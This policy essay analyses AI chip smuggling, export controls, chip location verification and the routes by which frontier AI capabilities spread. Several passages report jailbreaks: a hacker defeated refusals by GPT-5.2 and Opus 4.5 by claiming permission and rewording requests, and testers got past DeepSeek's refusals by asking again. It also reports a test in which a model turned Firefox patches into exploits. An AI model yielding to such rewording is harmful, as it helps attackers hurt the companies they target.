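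Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its figure partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for drugs because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the records. That seems right, but the calculation depends on the share of chips detected rather than the share of smugglers, and large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. If so, investigators could miss most smugglers and still know about most of the smuggled chips, and the true total would be nearer the low end.

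Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had made rough counts of sellers. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 but spoke to only 25, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later but spoke to only 11. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. The usual range for each seller was 204 to 12,000 chips a year, a nearly 60-fold spread. Epoch then allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

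The final figure is a weighted average of the two methods' estimates. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated. But the methods share some evidence, and the same chips may appear in both, so Epoch's interval is probably too narrow.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives medians and 90 per cent intervals, which Epoch converted to H100-equivalents.

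| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the gap between Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, and one of these, the B200, counts as about 2.5 H100s. The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

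The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them draw on the third, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. The estimates also change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single indictment.

Smuggling seems to increase when controls tighten. The *Financial Times* found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in China between April and July 2025, while the H20 ban was in force. Epoch converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had averaged roughly 45,000 a quarter until the ban. The black market may have replaced much of the raw processing power lost to the ban, although dealers would have smuggled some of the chips anyway, and smuggled chips and H20s are good at different things.

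### Accusations and convictions

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute on Epoch's list, and no court has decided either. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. The prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, all in April and May 2025, though other passages in the indictment imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

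The other case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may be in China, but the gap doesn't prove it. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

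If both cases failed, about 30,000 H100-equivalents would remain on the list. One of the remaining cases, which covers 1,776 H100s, rests on a plea deal. The strongest evidence therefore covers a very small part of the trade, which is to be expected because prosecutions take years and most of the smuggling is recent. Few people still doubt that some smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

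The way companies sell chips makes diversion easier. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tells Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Any of them can send it elsewhere, and most of these handovers take place outside the United States.

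The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to follow this trail with resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as extremely constrained. It relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Feldgoise thinks preventing all smuggling is impossible and the agency should aim to break up the large rings. That is a sensible way to use a small staff if two schemes really did move most of the detected chips.

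### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet, which gave them access without smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that these rentals supplied more than twice as much compute as smuggling.

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
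| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain of the four. It is based on press reports and tender documents about particular data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million, which offers some reassurance.

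The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly with each other, but if the rented chips are all in one Malaysian building, the Chinese customer's distance from them hardly matters. ChinaTalk's argument that delays in sending data over long distances would probably prevent such runs is therefore unconvincing. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article makes a similar point and suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a greater obstacle.

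Renting access to chips is a form of displacement, like that which followed crackdowns on opium, except that the original rule left the alternative legal. The United States moved to restrict it with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies of chips.

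The threshold is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre crosses it by supplying such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of processing speed used in the export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule adds those together. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unrelated providers. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, but it might be enough to run one for paying users.

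The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. When a designer orders an advanced chip from a foreign factory, the factory has to presume that the chip is restricted, and the rule gives designers with ties to restricted countries fewer ways to show that it isn't. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced, along with an American control on exporting the weights of some AI models.

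The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show users of shops and social media, and this may weaken it considerably. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, is a customer of what ChinaTalk estimates to be one of the largest data centres in Southeast Asia, and recommending videos is a large part of its business. The same chips can also train language models. The rule forbids switching them to that use without a licence, but enforcing this requires detecting the switch.

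BIS will need the operators of foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and foreign governments to tolerate its demands. Under the rule, countries that allow evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. BIS may also be slower to enforce the rule because it didn't write it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had done so, which a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

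### Checking where a chip is

If BIS could check the location of chips remotely, a few officials could monitor millions of them. In the inspection game, halving the cost of an inspection halves the rate of violations. Several proposals aim to make inspections almost free by using the delay of a signal to estimate where a chip is.

To check where a chip is, a regulator or manufacturer sets up trusted servers in known places. A server sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature proves that the reply came from that chip, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from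 Singapore and would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there.

The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank IAPS therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. IAPS finds that companies could probably add it through software alone at fairly low cost, and recommends combining it with a central register of chips.

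Location verification can still be evaded. A smuggler who managed to copy the key out of a chip could send its responses from an ordinary computer in Singapore. If the owner keeps a chip offline, it doesn't respond at all, so an inspector learns that it is missing but not where it went. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET findings reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres.

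In a 2026 CSET study, Feldgoise and two colleagues compared signal delay with inspections in person, by video and by post, inventory software, and several other ways of locating a chip electronically. Only in-person inspections and signal delay were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of circumstances, and in-person inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them.

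A result that holds in every simulation doesn't depend on a single favorable assumption, but simulations can include only the tricks their designers thought of. Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET therefore sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious readings.

A more basic objection is that location may be the wrong thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks are therefore not enough on their own, since they do nothing about remote access, but they can still help catch smugglers, who have to move the chip. The article also claims that tracking isn't feasible at scale, but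 that claim has become harder to defend. Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), although its trade association had called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software tracks chips' locations using signal delay and other server data, and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the chips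 in use, and Nvidia has given no starting date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 required exporters to fit chips with security mechanisms and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July lawmakers moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

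The act is not yet law. The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes chip-tracking requirements, and the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, make licences for remote access a statutory requirement, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

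The tracking requirement's effect will depend on what the Commerce Department accepts. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which gave the department up to a year to act and let it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a data centre expecting an audit can move the evidence first. Faisal describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. If the department accepts inventory monitoring alone, the law could add a lot of paperwork without making smuggling much harder.

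### Holding China back or building up its industry

Supporters of the controls can point to how little compute China has. Its 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about 14 per cent of the world's 20 million, or 9 per cent without rented chips. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought a fifth of the world's AI chips, or 4 million H100-equivalents. They actually have about 0.9 million in foreign chips in China and rent about 1 million more. On that assumption, the controls have cut their access to foreign compute by about half, or by more than three quarters if they lose the rented chips. A fifth may be too high, since the world total includes chips that companies such as Google make mainly for their own data centres. But even if Chinese companies would have bought only an eighth, the foreign chips in China would be less than 40 per cent of that amount.

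Smuggled chips are also expensive. In one case on Epoch's list, servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, servers worth about $180 million sold for $230 million. Buyers paid between 1.3 and 2 times the normal price. This risk premium is much smaller than for cocaine, but it is a heavy cost for a company that needs thousands of chips. Buyers also get no help from Nvidia when something breaks.

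The case against the controls is that they have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei, the largest, has supplied about 1.25 million Ascend chips since early 2024, or 700,000 H100-equivalents, and around ten other companies have together sold another 200,000. Chinese-made chips now provide about twice as much compute as legal imports. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted purchases. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the later H200 decision eased China's chip shortage in the short term but didn't appear to slow its drive to use its own chips.

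These figures show that the Chinese industry has grown, but not how much of the growth the controls caused, because China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese designer after analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei Ascend processor, so part of the compute counted as domestic probably came from chips made in Taiwan. It is also uncertain whether the chips perform as well as their makers say.

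The effect of export controls on Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they lack customers or manufacturing capacity. If they lack customers, every Nvidia chip that Washington blocks gives them a sale and money for research, so the controls speed up their progress. If they lack capacity, extra orders only raise their prices. The evidence so far favours the second explanation. Chinese companies have smuggled in hundreds of thousands of foreign chips at a premium and rented a million H100-equivalents abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei could supply all they wanted. Huawei's better chip, the Ascend 910C, has about three quarters of the processing power of an H100 and less than a third that of a B200.

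Controls on chips and controls on machinery have different effects, although people often argue about them as one policy. Blocking chip sales creates demand for Chinese chips, whereas blocking sales of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips China can make. A government that blocked the chips but sold the machines would increase demand for Chinese chips and help China meet it. Selling H200s while restricting the machines is more defensible in theory, because it might take customers from Huawei, but if Tang and Tran are right, China would buy the chips and still go on building its own industry.

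Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. That is probably true, but a temporary chokepoint can still be useful. Chinese-made chips now provide about 4.5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Their share would reach a fifth in a little over two years if it doubled every year, or in almost seven if it grew by a quarter each year.

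## How AI capabilities spread despite chip controls

Chip controls limit an actor's compute, but the danger comes from what the actor can do with a model. A capability that first appears in a frontier model can reach people without frontier compute in at least five ways. They can wait until better methods reduce the compute needed to train such a model, download an open-weight model with the same capability, train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, steal the stronger model's weights, or buy access to it from a reseller. A chip shortage is a serious obstacle to training such a model from scratch and a partial obstacle to training on another model's answers, but it does little to stop the other three.

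### Training the same model with less compute

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because they keep improving their algorithms and training data. To measure this, researchers can pick a test score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before it, and calculate how fast the compute needed fell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check the results of a statistical model.

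*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and few models reach any given score.

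MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, a 16-fold to 60-fold fall. One reader objected in a comment that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, drive the result, since almost any later model looks efficient beside them. Data from Epoch AI show that the choice of comparison clearly changes the answer several times over. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's general index as GPT-5 and Grok 4, two American models from the previous summer. It took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and about an 86th of Grok 4's, though the compute figures for both American models are speculative.

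A tenfold annual gain would also compound to a million-fold gain in six years, which seems too much for algorithms alone. Better data probably explains part of it, and another part may come from methods that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measures to two such methods, one of them the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one comparison, the transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold in a very small run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. An actor with few chips may therefore gain less than the usual estimates suggest. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to a frontier model means extrapolating across a 100,000-fold difference in compute.

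### How long a shortage of compute delays an actor

If an actor has 1/*k* of the compute it needs, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, it has to wait log *k* / log *r* years. The table gives the wait for an actor with a hundredth of the required compute, and for the same actor after smugglers double its supply.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait with 1/100 | Wait with 1/50 | Time saved by doubling |
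|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 5.6 years | 12 months |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 3.6 years | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 3.6 months |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 months |

Each doubling of compute saves the same amount of time but takes twice as many chips as the one before, so both smuggling and the effort to stop it have diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute. If so, smuggling has increased China's compute by about half, which saves 4.4 months at the threefold rate and 2.1 months at the tenfold rate. A single developer that got most of the smuggled chips would save more time.

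The calculation assumes that the actor's compute stays the same, that it learns new methods at once, and that they work as well for it as for the leaders. The first assumption overstates the wait. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years. An actor that spent the same amount each year on up-to-date chips would wait 3.2 years instead of 4.2, or 1.7 instead of 2, though export controls aim to prevent such purchases. The other two assumptions understate the wait, though new methods do spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

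### Why the leaders get there first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys a better model, so efficiency also helps the companies with the most compute.

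Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 1, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year. After two years the follower can do what the leader could do at the start. But by then the leader can train a model that would once have taken 10,000 units, even without buying more chips. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, and that these capabilities will then spread. A government that supervises a few large companies could therefore see most new dangers before they become common.

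This argument is about who gets a capability first, and is of little use in judging how much harm the capability does once others have it. A lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the best-funded laboratory has almost no advantage at that task. If there is a similar ceiling on how much a model can help someone make a known nerve agent, followers will eventually reach it, however far ahead the leaders are in mathematics or programming.

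### The open-weight lag

An actor that cannot train a capable model can wait for someone else to publish one. How long it must wait depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The main measurements of this gap come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

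| Publisher and date | Models and ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

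Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, but on CAISI's broader tests it was eight months behind. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, though the network had no defenders. The lag shows no clear trend over time. AISI found that it was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since narrowed, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, and its latest estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range.

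A lag of three to eight months is much shorter than the two to four years in the delay calculation, partly because the companies publishing the best open-weight models have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of these companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company with a tenth of the required compute would wait 2.1 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or one year if it fell tenfold. These companies also keep adding chips. If their compute grew about fourfold a year, the trend that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites for notable models, the waits would shrink to about 11 and 7 months. Copying from the leaders could explain the remaining difference.

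If this explanation is right, chip controls slow the spread of capabilities mainly by limiting how fast Chinese developers' compute grows, which also delays everyone who relies on those developers' models. But any one developer could end that delay by releasing a strong enough open-weight model. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, and controls on exports to China would not stop an American company from publishing a much stronger one.

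The measured lag also starts when a company releases its closed model. It leaves out any months the developer had the model before releasing it, so the time between a capability first existing and appearing in an open model is longer than the table shows.

Once a model is published, cost is a small obstacle to using it. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated attack (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word) cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An attacker still needs many chips to run thousands of copies at once, but not to run a single capable assistant.

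Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. AISI's testers found few safeguards in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

### Learning from another model's answers

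In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Epoch AI judges from patchy evidence that this can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold compared with developing them independently, though probably not tenfold. A fivefold reduction would save an actor about 18 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 8 months if it falls tenfold a year. That is more than twice the time the actor would gain from doubling its chips.

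Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the weaker model learns from what the stronger one can already do. It also works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered 71.5 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on the usual tests than in real work, which would make open-weight models' lag look shorter than it is.

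Developers can try to stop distillation by looking for customers who request suspiciously many answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion have been enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If a similar amount were enough for Claude, Anthropic would have had to block more than 96 per cent of those tokens to prevent distillation.

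### Stolen weights and resold access

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to wait for efficiency gains or for anyone to publish, and can spread a model that its developer has never released. Unlike Khan's centrifuge designs, stolen weights are the finished product. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, and nobody has published an estimate of the lag for this route.

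Capabilities also spread through resold access, in which a reseller opens accounts with a developer and sells their use to people the developer would refuse. These customers need no chips, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore cut them off, which makes this the easiest of the five routes to close once someone notices it. Resale is hard to notice, however, because a reseller can mix the requests of a few criminals with those of many ordinary customers. Resellers can also supply other companies with the model's answers for use in distillation.

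### Controlling the models themselves

Governments have tried to control weights directly. The US AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to most countries. It exempted open-weight models. The US government repealed the rule without ever enforcing it.

The threshold would have gone out of date quickly. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so one of the best models of 2025 would have fallen below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how regulators have to keep lowering their thresholds as training becomes more efficient, until a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Each reduction would also cover more companies with harmless models, so enforcement would become both more expensive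 and less effective.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports that, until the list is final, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

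China could do more than any other government to lengthen the open-weight lag, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. The exemption for existing models is sensible, since nobody could recall them. Licensing future releases matters more, because even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to stop a particularly dangerous model before publication. But the commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the government wants the world to use Chinese models, so it has little reason to refuse many licences.

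*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient now that capable models run on local hardware, because nobody can detect misuse or verify what a model is for. It proposes taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with credits for developers who help reduce them. The paper is right that monitoring fails once a model runs on a private machine, and a tax would at least influence developers' decisions before release. But it would have little effect on a company in a country that declined to collect it, and it is hard to set a tax that reflects the harm of a single catastrophic misuse.

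Developers can also restrict a model voluntarily. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Free open-weight models are already very useful for many hacking tasks, according to an article in the security publication Lawfare, but the article acknowledges that one of them, Kimi 2.5, was weaker than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its suggestion that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over Mythos moot therefore seems premature. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi 2.5's successor, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest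 frontier models.

The strongest hacking abilities stayed out of open models for at least three months. Restricted release may not be the reason, since competitors need time to train a new model anyway. Restriction makes resale and distillation harder, but it doesn't stop another company from developing the same ability and publishing it.

### Attackers with open models

Criminals are already using capabilities that have spread in these ways. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals originally built these programs to test their clients' defences, but attackers now combine them with what the agency calls "cheap, capable open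 models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

This is direct evidence that open weights and resold access give useful capabilities to people who intend harm, but much weaker evidence of new kinds of harm. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. However, attacks have become faster and cheaper, and a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

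The NCSC doesn't say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so its account can't show which route matters more. Developers' reports don't show this either. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Misuse counts from developers of closed models therefore probably miss some of the most serious cases.

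An experiment from October 2026 suggests what such attackers could do. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The published fixes pointed to the flaws, so the model did not have to discover them itself, but users could not yet install the update that would have protected them.

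## How much leakage dangerous AI capabilities allow

Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox were a test and harmed nobody. If criminals made the same attacks with a downloaded model, the damage would depend on how many of them had it. How harm grows with the number of users differs from one capability to another. Controls that keep out half the users prevent about half the damage when each user adds a little harm, but they may achieve very little when a single user can cause a catastrophe.

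### Crime and national advantage

Fraud and routine hacking do harm roughly in proportion to the number of people who commit them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. His instructions were vague, and the models supplied much of the skill he lacked. He told them he had permission to test his targets' defences. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past each objection by rewording the request.

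If 1,000 people like him each broke into 14 companies, keeping the tools from 500 of them would prevent 7,000 break-ins. Controls of this kind can leak badly and still be worthwhile, as long as they cost less than the damage they prevent. Policing can likewise be worthwhile even when its effects are temporary. In May 2024, an international police operation shut down Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, but it was back by October. Uren compares such work to mowing a lawn, which has to be done repeatedly.

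The military and economic advantage a country gains from AI depends on how much AI capability it has compared with its rivals. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. ChinaTalk estimates that the rest of the world has about six times as much AI compute as China, and would have a little over seven times as much if no chips had been smuggled. Smuggling has therefore narrowed the lead, but no single shipment has made much difference.

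This could change if someone built a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Horowitz and Kahn call the idea ambiguous and unproven, but they accept that a superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. A lead of a few months could then matter more than all the years before it.

### When one holder is enough

An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control could kill millions of people even if only one actor was responsible. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a simple model to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once thousands or millions of individuals have the power to end it. Suppose that *n* actors hold a dangerous capability, each with a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 −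 *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses an invented yearly risk of 0.1 per cent per actor.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Average wait for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 100 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 10.5 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1.6 years |

Halving the number of holders lowers the ten-year risk much more when there are few of them. A cut from 20 to 10 lowers it from 18 to 9.5 per cent, while a cut from 1,000 to 500 leaves it above 99 per cent and adds only about a year to the average wait. That year may help, but only if someone uses it to reduce the danger in another way.

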